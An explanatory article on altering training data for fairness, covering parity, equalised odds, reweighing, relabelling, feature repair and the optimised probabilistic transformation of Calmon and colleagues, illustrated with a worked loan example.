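# Altering Data Before Learning for Fairness: Optimised Transformations and Fair Representations

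## What altering the data is meant to achieve

Fairness pre-processing means changing a dataset before training a machine learning model on it, so that the model's decisions depend less on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The usual setting is supervised learning. A bank, an employer or a court keeps records of past cases, each with features (income, district, earlier convictions) and a label (loan approved, applicant hired, no new arrest), and a model learns from them to predict the label of new cases. A denotes the sensitive attribute, X the features, Y the recorded label and Ŷ the model's decision, with 1 as the favourable outcome.

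Such records reflect the history that produced them. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018), which reports on a workshop of about fifty specialists, gives the example of bail. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the data show only who is arrested, and there is reason to think that arrests, especially for drugs, fall more heavily on minorities because police patrol them more. A model that fits the arrest data well will reproduce this skew. Errors can also fall unevenly when the records contain no prejudice. If a large population hires tutors and takes the SAT several times while a small one does not, the same score means different things in each, and a model that minimises average error will fit the large population better. Some outcomes are missing altogether, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Editing the data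 cannot recover these outcomes, so pre-processing is mainly a remedy for patterns that the records do contain.

### Why deleting the attribute fails

The simplest remedy is to delete the column that holds A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss this "fairness through unawareness" because datasets contain redundant encodings, meaning other features from which A can be predicted. Such features are called proxies. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting the relevant fields from his own Facebook profile would hide little. Proxies can also be used to discriminate deliberately. In redlining, US lenders refused mortgages in neighbourhoods with mostly minority residents, which they could do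 without recording anyone's race. Deleting A also makes it impossible to compare outcomes across groups. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, note that deletion may conceal indirect discrimination as well as leaving it in place.

Consider 400 loan applicants, 200 in each of two groups, whose only recorded feature is the region they live in.

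| Group and region | Applicants | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, north | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| Group 0, south | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Group 1, north | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Group 1, south | 150 | 45 | 105 |

Within each region, the lender approved both groups at the same rate, 70% in the north and 30% in the south. But most of group 0 lives in the north and most of group 1 in the south, so the overall approval rates (the groups' base rates) are 60% for group 0 and 40% for group 1.

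If we delete the group column and train a model on region alone, the rule with the fewest errors approves every northerner and refuses every southerner, because the lender approved 140 of 200 northerners and refused 140 of 200 southerners. This rule agrees with 280 of the 400 records. It also approves 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, so a gap of 20 points in the records becomes a gap of 50 in the decisions. Restoring the group column would not change the best rule, because the two groups have identical approval rates within each region. The gap widens because the decisions are yes or no, so a 70% chance of approval becomes certain approval and a 30% chance becomes certain refusal.

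### What counts as fair

Whether that 50-point gap is unfair depends on the definition. Demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides. Parity does not constrain who receives the positive decisions within each group. As Hardt and colleagues note, a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other and still match the percentages, which can happen without malice when training data on one group are scarce. Dwork and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a firm deliberately picks weak candidates from a minority to justify not hiring from it later. Parity for a whole group also does not guarantee parity for subsets of it. Where base rates differ, even a perfect predictor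 of Y violates parity, so enforcing parity usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

The 80% ratio compares the same two rates by division. With group 1 as the group that has the lower rate, it requires:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) / Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) ≥ 0.8

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) took this formula from US employment practice, where disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral procedure has widely different outcomes for different groups. In its hiring guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. The lender's records have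 a ratio of 0.67 and the region rule 0.33, so both fail. Like parity, the ratio doesn't take into account who is chosen within each group. It also doesn't measure the absolute difference between rates. Approval rates of 1% and 2% fail with a ratio of 0.5, while 85% and 100% pass with 0.85, even though only one group then faces any refusals.

The threshold may soon lose its official standing. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its rules effective 31 July 2026, after a Justice Department opinion that their disparate impact framework is inconsistent with federal employment discrimination law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's proposed withdrawal had gone to the White House for review, and National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for the agency's final action.

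Equalised odds brings in the recorded label. Hardt and colleagues require that, among people with the same label, both groups have the same chance of a positive decision:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1 this equalises true positive rates, and therefore false negative rates, and for y = 0 it equalises false positive rates. The weaker condition of equal opportunity keeps only the y = 1 part. The region rule fails both conditions badly. It approves 105 of the 120 people in group 0 whom the lender approved (87.5%), but only 35 of the 80 in group 1 (43.75%). The false positive rates are 56.25% for group 0 and 12.5% for group 1. *FairBalance* (2021), a pre-processing method that aims at equalised odds, averages the differences in the two rates to get the average odds difference, which is 43.75 percentage points here.

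Equalised odds has an advantage over parity in that a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Its weakness is that it treats the recorded label as the truth. A model that copied the lender's 400 decisions exactly would pass, whatever the lender's reasons had been, and would leave the 20-point parity gap unchanged. A lender also can't simply require both properties. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, each shared by both groups. Group 0's approval rate is then 0.6t + 0.4f and group 1's is 0.4t + 0.6f. These are equal only if t = f, which means the model approves good and bad prospects at the same rate.

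Individual fairness drops groups from the definition. Dwork and colleagues require that similar people receive similar treatment. Let M(x) be the probabilities of each outcome for person x, let d(x, y) be a distance that expresses how different two people are for the task at hand, and let D measure the difference between two sets of probabilities. Then for every pair of people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

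For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. Suppose a regulator sets the distance between any northerner and any southerner at 0.4, and the distance between people in the same region at zero. The region rule breaks the condition because northerners' and southerners' chances differ by 1. A lottery that approves northerners with probability 0.7 and southerners with probability 0.3 satisfies it, and approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. That 20-point gap is the largest the condition permits. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when no distance exceeds 1, the largest gap equals the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the least average distance that one group's members would have to move to match the other group's distribution. Here, half of group 0 would have to move from north to south, at 0.4 each, so the Earthmover distance is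 0.2.

So individual fairness misses gaps between groups when the distance d counts them as real differences, and the formula gives no way to find d. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would propose the distance and keep it open to public revision. Chouldechova and Roth reply that agreeing on it would already mean solving a hard problem of fairness. That objection is serious, but the group definitions avoid the problem only by leaving it out. Parity, the 80% ratio and equalised odds are all what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ. Region might track the value of the house that secures the loan, or it might reflect past redlining. The 400 records and every score above would be the same in either case. Choosing d(north, south) at least requires somebody to take a position on how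 much region should matter.

### Where to intervene

A developer can act on any of these definitions by changing the training data, the training procedure, or the finished model's outputs. Researchers call these methods pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, respectively. A typical in-processing method adds a penalty for unequal outcomes to the quantity minimised during training, so the developer needs control over the training code.

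Post-processing adjusts a model's decisions without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues use linear programming to find the best probability of approval for each combination of group and original decision. For the region rule, the most accurate solution under equalised odds approves about 70% of group 0's northerners, none of its southerners, all of group 1's northerners and about 30% of group 1's southerners. Both groups then have a true positive rate of about 61% and a false positive rate of about 39%, and agreement with the records falls from 70% to 61%. The adjustment takes little computation and needs no access to X, but it requires A for every new applicant and explicitly gives two northerners different chances of approval because of their group.

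Calmon and colleagues call pre-processing the most flexible of the three approaches, since it works independently of the modelling algorithm and can be done as part of a dataset's release. A data owner prepares the data once, and any vendor can then train any model on the result. Feldman and colleagues attribute their good accuracy to this freedom, because it lets them use any strong classifier. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation, lists their method as model-independent and notes that it was originally tested with logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes, which are quite different classifiers.

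### From fair data to a fair model

However, a property of the data need not carry over to a model trained on it. Suppose the data owner relabels 20 of group 0's approved northerners as refused, and 20 of group 1's refused southerners as approved. Each group now has 100 approvals out of 200, so the parity gap in the data is zero. But 120 of the 200 labels in the north are still approvals, against 80 of 200 in the south. The most accurate rule based on region is therefore still to approve northerners and refuse southerners, and its parity gap is still 50 points.

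The yes-or-no cut accounts for part of this failure. Calmon and colleagues analyse the case without the cut, in which a model reproduces the probabilities in the edited data. If the model receives A, its approval rate in group a is the sum over feature values x of Pr(Y = 1 | x, a) · Pr(x | a), where Y and x come from the edited data. That sum is the group's approval rate in the edited data, so the model preserves parity. If the vendor may not use A, the model can learn only Pr(Y = 1 | x), pooled across both groups, and its approval rate for each group generally differs from the rate in the edited data. In the relabelled data, such a model gives northerners a 60% chance and southerners 40%. Group 0's rate is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% and group 1's is 45%, so a 10-point gap has returned.

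Calmon and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when A is removed if the edited features already contain everything A could add about the edited label. Meeting this condition does not stop a hard cut from widening the gap between the groups. The lender's original records meet it, because region accounts for the whole difference between the groups, and the gap still went from 20 points to 50.

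A more reliable approach is to make A unpredictable from the features. Feldman and colleagues measure predictability by the balanced error rate, the average of a classifier's error rates on the two groups. Guessing "group 0" for every northerner and "group 1" for every southerner is wrong for 25% of each group, so the balanced error rate is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Any lending decision can be treated as a guess of A by reading approval as "group 0" and refusal as "group 1". With approval rates p₀ and p₁, this guess is wrong for 1 − p₀ of group 0 and p₁ of group 1, so its balanced error rate is (1 − (p₀ − p₁))/2. So if no classifier can guess A from the features with a balanced error rate below ε, no decision that uses only those features can have a parity gap above 1 − 2ε. At ε = 50% the gap must be zero, even for yes-or-no rules and no matter what the vendor trains the model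 to predict.

Methods for altering the data fall into two families. One edits or reweights records that keep their original meaning. An applicant's row still has a region and a decision, even if the region has changed from south to north, so an auditor can compare the new row with the old one and object to the change. The other family replaces the features with a representation Z, a list of numbers that an encoder computes from each person's record. The individual numbers in Z need not correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise, which makes the change much harder to inspect, but the encoder can remove information about A that is scattered across many features. It is difficult to establish how thoroughly it does so, because the bound on the parity gap holds only if no classifier can guess A, and the owner can test only some classifiers. Chouldechova and Roth warn that a downstream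 user with a more powerful model than the owner's may be able to recover the attribute.

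## Reweighing, relabelling and repairing features

The earliest methods for editing data leave the features unchanged and alter either the labels or each record's weight in training. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes three: relabelling (which the paper calls massaging), reweighing and resampling. Each produces a training set with no parity gap and uses the sensitive attribute only while preparing the data, so the finished model does not need it for new applicants.

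### Changing labels and weights

Relabelling begins with a model trained on the original records, which scores everyone by how likely a positive label is. Among the refused members of the disadvantaged group, the data owner takes those with the highest scores and relabels them as approved. The owner then relabels as refused the same number of approved people from the other group, starting with the lowest scores. The total number of approvals stays the same. Working from the decision boundary outwards should do the least harm to accuracy, since these are the cases about which the model is least certain. If g is the parity gap in the labels, n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes and n is their sum, the number of people to relabel in each group is:

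M = g · n₀ · n₁ / n

For the 400 loan applicants, M = 0.2 × 200 × 200 / 400 = 20. Northerners score higher than southerners, so the owner promotes group 1's 15 refused northerners and then 5 of its refused southerners. In group 0, the owner demotes the 15 approved southerners and 5 approved northerners. Both groups end up with 100 approvals, but region now predicts the label better than before. Of the 200 northerners, 150 are now labelled as approved, up from 140, compared with only 50 of the southerners. A model that uses only region still approves every northerner and no southerner. Even a model that outputs each region's approval probability instead of a yes or no now has a gap of 25 points between the groups, up from 20. Relabelling the cases nearest the boundary protects accuracy by removing exceptions to the regional pattern, but in this example that pattern separates the groups.

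Reweighing leaves the labels as they are. Each record with group a and label y receives the weight:

W(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of such records we would expect if group and label were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore receive more weight.

| Group and label | Records | Weight | Total weight |
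|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, approved | 120 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Group 0, refused | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Group 1, approved | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Group 1, refused | 120 | 0.83 | 100 |

After reweighing, each group has an approval rate of 50%. But the north contains 105 approvals from group 0, each weighted 0.83, and 35 from group 1, each weighted 1.25. These add up to 131 of the north's total weight of 200, so the weighted approval rate is still 66% in the north, against 34% in the south. A model that doesn't use group membership and approves anyone whose predicted probability is above one half makes the same decisions as before, and the 50-point gap remains. If the probabilities are used directly as scores, the gap between the groups' average scores is about 16 points, a small improvement on 20.

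Giving the model the group column would not change its yes-or-no decisions. Its estimates for northerners would be 61% in group 0 and 78% in group 1, and for southerners 22% and 39%, so northerners would still be above one half and southerners below it. The weights depend only on group and label, so they cannot remove the link between region and label.

Kamiran and Calders resample the data for learning algorithms that cannot use weights. They delete and duplicate records until each of the four combinations has the size that independence implies, which is 100 in the example. Uniform sampling chooses these records at random, while preferential sampling chooses those nearest the decision boundary. On the 400 applicants, preferential sampling leaves 67.5% of the northern records positive, so it fails in the same way.

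### How the simple edits performed

Kamiran and Calders consider it likely, but not guaranteed, that balanced data will give a balanced model. They tested this with tenfold cross-validation, editing only the training records and testing on unedited ones. They first checked the effect of deleting the sensitive attribute. On Census Income, a set of 48,842 US records for predicting who earns over $50,000, a decision tree had a parity gap between men and women of 16.48 points with the sex column and 16.65 without it. On the Dutch census of 2001, deletion reduced the gap from 34.91 points to a still large 17.92.

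Their edits did much better on Census Income than one would expect from the 400 applicants. Preferential sampling cut the decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. With a classifier that assigns each record the majority label of the seven most similar records, the gap fell from 17.93 points to 0.11. Relabelling also did well, while reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse.

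The difference probably lies in how people's scores are spread. The 400 applicants have only two possible scores, 70% and 30%, and both are too far from one half for modest edits to move them across it. Census records have a dozen or so features, so many people score close to the cutoff, and a small shift changes the decisions about them. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, Kamiran and Calders relabelled the data and varied the number of neighbours the classifier uses from 1 to 19. As it averaged over more neighbours, it responded less to individual labels, and both the remaining gap and the accuracy rose. A vendor who prefers a smooth, noise-resistant model may therefore get less fairness from the same edited data.

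It may not always be right to remove the whole gap. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a car insurer whose male customers have had more accidents. Refusing people with many accidents would mean refusing more men, which they consider acceptable because the accident record explains the difference. Their reweighing and relabelling methods still aim to remove any difference in base rates, and they left a conditional version to future work.

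These methods remain in use, partly because they are easy to apply. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found pre-processing in 37.9% of the GitHub projects it examined, and resampling was the most common form. In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on privacy-protected synthetic data, reweighing gave the most stable improvement of the three pre-processing methods compared.

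### The disparate impact remover

Feldman and colleagues took the opposite course, keeping the labels and changing the features so that they no longer reveal the group. They begin with a test of whether a dataset needs repair. Let β be the share of the disadvantaged group that receives a positive decision. If a decision fails the 80% ratio, the other group's rate is above 1.25β, so the gap is more than β/4. Reading the decision as a guess of the group then gives a balanced error rate below:

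1/2 − β/8

The auditor trains a classifier to guess the group with the lowest possible balanced error rate. If that rate is still above the threshold, Feldman and colleagues certify the data as free of disparate impact. For the 400 applicants, β is 0.4 and the threshold is 45%. Guessing the group from region gives a balanced error rate of 25%, so the data fail the test.

The certificate depends on β, however, and a later decision may be more selective than the recorded one. Suppose the best possible guess had a balanced error rate of 46%, enough to pass. Approval rates could still differ by up to 8 points, so a lender could approve 18% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, a ratio of 0.56. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the test becomes weaker as β approaches zero. In their experiments on three datasets, each in its original form and in 20 repaired versions, the few wrongly certified cases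 were very close to the threshold.

The repair itself works on one numerical feature at a time. Let F_a(x) be the share of group a with a value of x or less, which gives each person a rank within their own group. Let Q_a(u) be the value found at rank u in group a. At every rank, the data owner takes the median of the groups' values, Q*(u), and gives it to everyone at that rank:

x̃ = Q*(F_a(x))

With two groups, the median is the midpoint. Because a full repair may destroy useful information, a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves:

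x̃ = (1 − λ) · x + λ · Q*(F_a(x))

Take five applicants from each group, with incomes in thousands of dollars.

| Rank in group | Group 0 | Group 1 | Full repair (both groups) | Half repair, group 0 | Half repair, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Second | 40 | 26 | 33 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| Third | 50 | 34 | 42 | 46 | 38 |
| Fourth | 60 | 44 | 52 | 56 | 48 |
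| Highest | 90 | 60 | 75 | 82.5 | 67.5 |

A lender who approves incomes of at least 45 would accept three people from group 0 and one from group 1 before any repair, three and two after the half repair, and two and two after the full repair. The full repair makes the two columns of incomes identical, so no cut-off can produce a gap between the groups.

The repair never changes the order within each group, so a model can still rank the stronger candidates in a group higher. Feldman and colleagues also prove that the median minimises the total Earthmover distance from the groups' original distributions. In the table, the full repair moves incomes by 8.6 on average and the half repair by 4.3. The order between groups does change. The group 1 applicant who earns 44 now appears to earn 52 and gets the loan, while the group 0 applicant who earns 50 appears to earn 42 and does not. A model trained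 on repaired incomes also needs repaired incomes for new applicants, and the lender can compute these only if it knows each applicant's group.

Feldman and colleagues measured how much repair reduced utility, which they define as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the recorded label. On the Adult data, another name for the same census records, a full repair for gender lowered a support vector machine's utility from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, which labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, a full repair for age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Repairing Adult for both race and gender lowered utility about as much as whichever single repair lowered it more.

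The method needs features with an order, so Feldman and colleagues first removed unordered categories. In Adult, these include the relationship field, whose values of husband and wife effectively reveal a person's sex. The drop from 74% to 72% on Adult doesn't include any loss from this removal, so it may understate the total loss. Part of the method's advantage over earlier work may also come from the classifiers. Even on unrepaired data, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the baseline in the earlier comparison, and they suggest that giving both labels equal weight in training may explain this.

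### Features that reveal the group together

Even if every feature is repaired perfectly on its own, the features in combination can still reveal a person's group. Suppose that incomes are distributed identically in both groups, and so are savings, but people with high incomes have high savings in group 0 and low savings in group 1. The repair then changes nothing, and a lender who requires both to be above the median approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Quantile repair preserves ranks within each group, so it also preserves this pattern when the original distributions differ.

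Johndrow and Lum demonstrated the problem in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), using 10,000 simulated people with two features. The second feature depended on the first much more strongly in one group than in the other. They trained a linear regression without the group column and compared its predictions for the two groups. Repairing each feature separately brought the two distributions of predictions closer, but one group kept a much longer tail of high predictions.

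Their remedy is to repair the features in a chain. The data owner ranks each person on the first feature against others in the same group, then on the second feature against others who share both their group and their repaired first feature, and so on. Each repaired feature is then independent of the group and of all the features before it, so the whole set is independent of the group. In the simulation, this made the two distributions of predictions nearly identical. But the chain needs a good statistical model of every feature given the earlier ones, and any error in those models lets information about the group back in. The repaired features also become harder to interpret. A count of earlier arrests has a fairly clear meaning when adjusted only for race, but not when also adjusted for age and several other repaired columns.

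Johndrow and Lum also explain that quantile repair cannot handle a feature with only two values, because it sends every "north" in a group to one value and every "south" to another. The repaired column then reveals as much as the original. They solve this by drawing ranks at random. In group 0, southerners occupy the bottom quarter of the ranks and northerners the rest. Each northerner draws a rank between 0.25 and 1 and becomes a southerner if it falls below 0.5, since half of all applicants live in the south. On average, this moves 50 of group 0's 150 northerners to the south, and the same procedure moves 50 of group 1's 150 southerners to the north, leaving each group evenly split between the regions.

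If a lender approves everyone now recorded as northern, there is no parity gap on average, whereas reweighing and relabelling left a gap of 50 points. The rule's expected agreement with the original records falls from 70% to 60%. The drawback for individuals is that chance alone determines which of group 0's northerners are no longer recorded as northern and are therefore refused a loan.

### Weights from influence functions

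Reweighing is attractive because it leaves everyone's record unchanged, and later researchers have tried to refine its weights. Kamiran and Calders's formula gives the same weight to everyone who shares a group and a label. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, instead compute a weight for each person using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were missing, without retraining it.

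Let θ be the model's fitted parameters, ℓᵢ its loss on example i, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how firmly the other examples hold the parameters in place. Removing example i shifts the parameters by approximately H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Any smooth quantity f that depends on the parameters, such as a fairness gap, then changes by about:

∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Li and Liu calculate each training example's influence on the fairness gap and on the prediction loss, both measured on separate validation data. They then use a linear program to find the smallest total reduction in weights that closes the estimated gap without raising the estimated loss, and retrain the model with the new weights.

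The estimates are less accurate for groups of examples than for single ones. When Li and Liu removed 500 Adult records one at a time and retrained, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. For groups of 250 records, the predictions still correlated strongly with the actual changes but had larger errors, so they added tuning parameters to compensate. The theory also requires a convex loss, which logistic regression has. Neural networks don't, so for those they adjust only the last layer. In most of their tests, their method improved fairness with no loss of accuracy, while relabelling, reweighing and preferential sampling gave no stable improvement and sometimes widened the gap in true positive rates. These older methods aim at parity, so their poor results on true positive rates count only partly against them.

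Individual weights can close the gap for the 400 applicants, which the four group-and-label weights cannot do. If the owner lowers the weight of all 140 approved northerners and all 140 refused southerners to 0.43, half of each region is positive by weight, and a model that uses only region gives everyone the same chance. But the model then no longer distinguishes between applicants. When region is the only feature and the group is hidden, no set of weights can close the gap without this loss.

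*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each example's influence on the two groups' losses separately. It reduces the weights of examples whose removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one. One version gives the same weight to all examples that help the advantaged group and harm the other. A second version uses linear programming to find a weight for each example while limiting the loss of accuracy.

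Across seven datasets and four fairness measures, IFFair had a smaller gap than other pre-processing methods in 254 of 304 comparisons using logistic regression and 85 of 106 using a neural network. These counts do not reflect the size of the differences. The neural network results below show how much the outcome varied across the five datasets whose original parity gap exceeded 10 points. They compare the version of IFFair with individual weights to a method that weights each combination of group and label by the inverse of its frequency, a close relative of Kamiran and Calders's reweighing.

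| Dataset | Parity gap in points: original / inverse frequency / IFFair | Accuracy: original / inverse frequency / IFFair |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 13.5 / 25.3 / 4.0 | 76.0% / 76.0% / 79.0% |
| Adult | 19.3 / 20.2 / 17.3 | 84.2% / 80.3% / 84.1% |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 16.0 / 3.7 / 8.4 | 62.0% / 59.2% / 61.7% |
| Communities and Crime | 43.2 / 32.0 / 38.2 | 81.0% / 74.4% / 79.5% |
| MEPS (medical care) | 11.6 / 8.7 / 7.1 | 85.2% / 78.5% / 85.2% |

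IFFair keeps accuracy close to the original on every dataset, but it leaves most of the gap on Adult and on Communities and Crime. On COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, the much simpler inverse-frequency weights reduce the gap further but lose more accuracy. Some of that loss comes from the formula Yang and colleagues chose for the comparison. Inverse-frequency weights give positive labels half of the total weight whatever their original share, which is about 24% in Adult. Kamiran and Calders's weights would have kept that share at 24%, so these results do not show how the original reweighing compares with IFFair.

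## The optimised probabilistic transformation

Reweighing, relabelling and feature repair each follow a fixed procedure, and none of them limits how much any one person's record may change. Calmon and colleagues treated the task as an optimisation problem. The data owner sets limits on how far apart the groups' outcomes may be and how much the records of each type of person may change. A solver then looks for the edit that meets both limits while changing the dataset as a whole as little as possible. The edit can change features and labels together, and it is random, so two identical records may be changed differently.

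### The optimisation problem

The optimisation solves for a table of probabilities, with a row for each type of person (a combination of group a, features x and label y) and a column for each possible edited record (x′, y′). The entry T(x′, y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that a person of type (a, x, y) receives the record (x′, y′). No entry is negative, and each row adds up to one. The 400 loan applicants come in eight types (two groups, two regions, two labels) and there are four possible edited records, so their table has 32 entries. The owner edits the dataset by drawing a new record for each person from the row for their type. Group membership never changes. The features must have a finite number of values, so the owner has to sort ages or incomes into bands first.

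The solver chooses the table that minimises the difference between the edited and original distributions:

minimise Δ(P(x′, y′), P(x, y))

The owner can choose the measure Δ, such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible records, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A small Δ is meant to ensure that a model trained on the edited data resembles one trained on the original data, such as a bank's existing lending policy. However, neither of the distributions that Δ compares includes the group, so if the owner withdraws an approval from a northerner in group 0 and grants one to a northerner in group 1, the changes cancel out and Δ stays at zero.

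The discrimination constraint has two forms. The first compares each group's edited outcomes with a target distribution P_T, and the second compares the groups with each other:

J(P(y′ | a), P_T(y′)) ≤ ε, for every group a and both labels

J(P(y′ | a₁), P(y′ | a₂)) ≤ ε, for every pair of groups and both labels

In both forms, J measures how far a ratio is from one:

J(p, q) = |p/q − 1|

With a target approval rate of 50% and a tolerance ε of 0.1, every group's approval rate must lie between 45% and 55%. Calmon and colleagues suggest the dataset's overall rate as a simple target, but concede that it may perpetuate bias in the records. They consider the choice of a fairer target largely an open question. The pairwise form needs no target, but the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of groups. This matters because they prefer to constrain all combinations of race and sex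 jointly. Legal rules tend to take one attribute at a time, which is less strict.

The ratio measure comes from the 80% rule. In the pairwise form, a tolerance of 0.25 on approvals is equivalent to an 80% ratio, since 1/1.25 = 0.8. But J also applies to refusals, so approval rates of 85% and 100%, which pass the 80% rule, fail this test because the refusal rates are 15% and 0%. The measure is also strict when outcomes are rare. With a target approval rate of 2% and a tolerance of 0.1, every group's approval rate must be between 1.8% and 2.2%. In the paper's conference version, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon and colleagues warn that the measure may be unnecessarily restrictive in such cases.

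An owner could also impose the constraint separately within segments of the population, such as regions. The lender's records would then pass unedited, because both groups have the same approval rate within each region. The choice between the overall and segmented constraints therefore depends on whether the owner considers region a legitimate explanation for the gap. Calmon and colleagues leave the segmented version to future work and note that each segment would need enough people for reliable statistics.

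### The distortion limit

The owner assigns a cost δ to changing the record (x, y) into (x′, y′), with zero for no change. Every type of person then has a limit on the expected cost:

E[δ((x, y), (x′, y′)) | a, x, y] ≤ c(a, x, y)

If the limit for a type of record is zero, records of that type can't be changed. Giving a change an infinite cost rules it out for everyone. If all costs are either 0 or 1, the limit c is the highest permitted probability of an undesirable change.

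Setting a limit for each type protects small groups of people. If the owner instead limited only the average applicant's chance of a changed label to 5%, 20 of the 400 applicants' labels could change, including those of 10 of the 15 approved southerners in group 0.

Even a limit for each type restricts only the average change over the random draws. One referee for NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected in a published report that a few people could still have their features shifted drastically. An infinite penalty can rule out the most extreme changes, but low odds don't help an applicant who had a 1-in-12 chance of losing an approval and lost it.

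Calmon and colleagues describe the distortion limit as promoting individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues' condition compares the treatment of similar people, whereas the distortion limit compares each person's edited record with their original one. The table may treat two people with the same region and label differently because of their groups. However, if δ behaves like a distance and both people have the limit c, their edited records will be at most 2c apart on average.

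Without a distortion limit, and if the target is the overall rate, the owner can solve the problem perfectly but uselessly by replacing everyone's record with a random draw from the whole population. In the loan example, each person would become an approved northerner with probability 35%, a refused northerner with 15%, an approved southerner with 15% and a refused southerner with 35%. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50%, and Δ would be zero because the overall distribution would be unchanged. But if the owner edits new applicants in the same way, their recorded regions would be random, and a rule that approves northerners would match their real outcomes half of the time, down from 70%.

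The referee who objected to the averaged limit also asked whether a small Δ provably keeps a classifier useful. Total variation partly guarantees this, because the error rates of a fixed rule that uses only the features can differ by at most Δ between the original and edited datasets. The guarantee does not cover new people whose features the owner edits but whose real outcomes stay the same. For them, the classifier's usefulness depends on the distortion limit.

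### Why the problem is convex

An optimisation problem is convex if any weighted average of two allowed solutions is also allowed, and its objective value is never worse than the same weighted average of their objective values. A convex problem has no local minima that are worse than the global minimum, so a solver cannot get stuck in one.

Here, every quantity that the owner constrains is a weighted sum of table entries, with weights known from the data. A group's edited approval rate, for instance, is:

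P(y′ = 1 | a) = Σ P(x, y | a) · T(x′, 1 | a, x, y), summed over x, y and x′

The expected distortion and the edited distribution are also weighted sums. With a fixed target q, the condition |p/q − 1| ≤ ε means that p lies between (1 − ε)q and (1 + ε)q, which gives two linear inequalities. The pairwise form also becomes linear after multiplying by the denominator. If Δ is total variation, the problem is a linear program. KL divergence is nonlinear but convex, and Calmon and colleagues prove that a broad family of measures is also convex.

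This result is useful in practice, although one of the NIPS referees called it obvious. When a solver finds that a convex problem has no solution, the owner knows that no edit can satisfy all the chosen limits and that at least one must be relaxed.

### Solving the case of the 400 applicants

Suppose the owner allows only label changes, assigns each a distortion of 1, and sets a target approval rate of 50% with a tolerance of 0.1. Every type has the same limit c on expected distortion, so c is the highest permitted chance that a person's label changes. Group 0's approvals must fall from 120 to 110 or fewer, and group 1's must rise from 80 to 90 or more, so at least ten labels must change in each group.

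A limit of 0.05 is infeasible because it allows, on average, only six withdrawals among the 120 approved people in group 0 and six new approvals among the 120 refused people in group 1. The smallest workable limit is 10/120, or 1/12. The only solution at that limit gives everyone approved in group 0 a 1/12 chance of losing the approval and everyone refused in group 1 a 1/12 chance of gaining one. In the north, group 0 loses 8.75 approvals on average and group 1 gains 1.25, so total approvals fall from 140 to 132.5. In the south, they rise from 60 to 67.5. The count of each of the four kinds of record changes by 7.5 out of 400, and half the sum of these changes gives a total variation of 0.0375.

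A higher limit lets the solver match withdrawals with grants in the same region so that they cancel out. Group 0 has only 15 approved southerners and group 1 only 15 refused northerners, which restricts the matching. For a limit c between 1/12 and 1/3, the smallest achievable loss is 0.05 − 0.15c. The table shows solutions with the fewest changes.

| Distortion limit | Loss (total variation) | Chance of losing approval, group 0 north | Chance of losing approval, group 0 south |
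|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No solution | – | – |
| 1/12 | 0.0375 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/6 | 0.025 | 7.1% | 16.7% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 4.8% | 33.3% |

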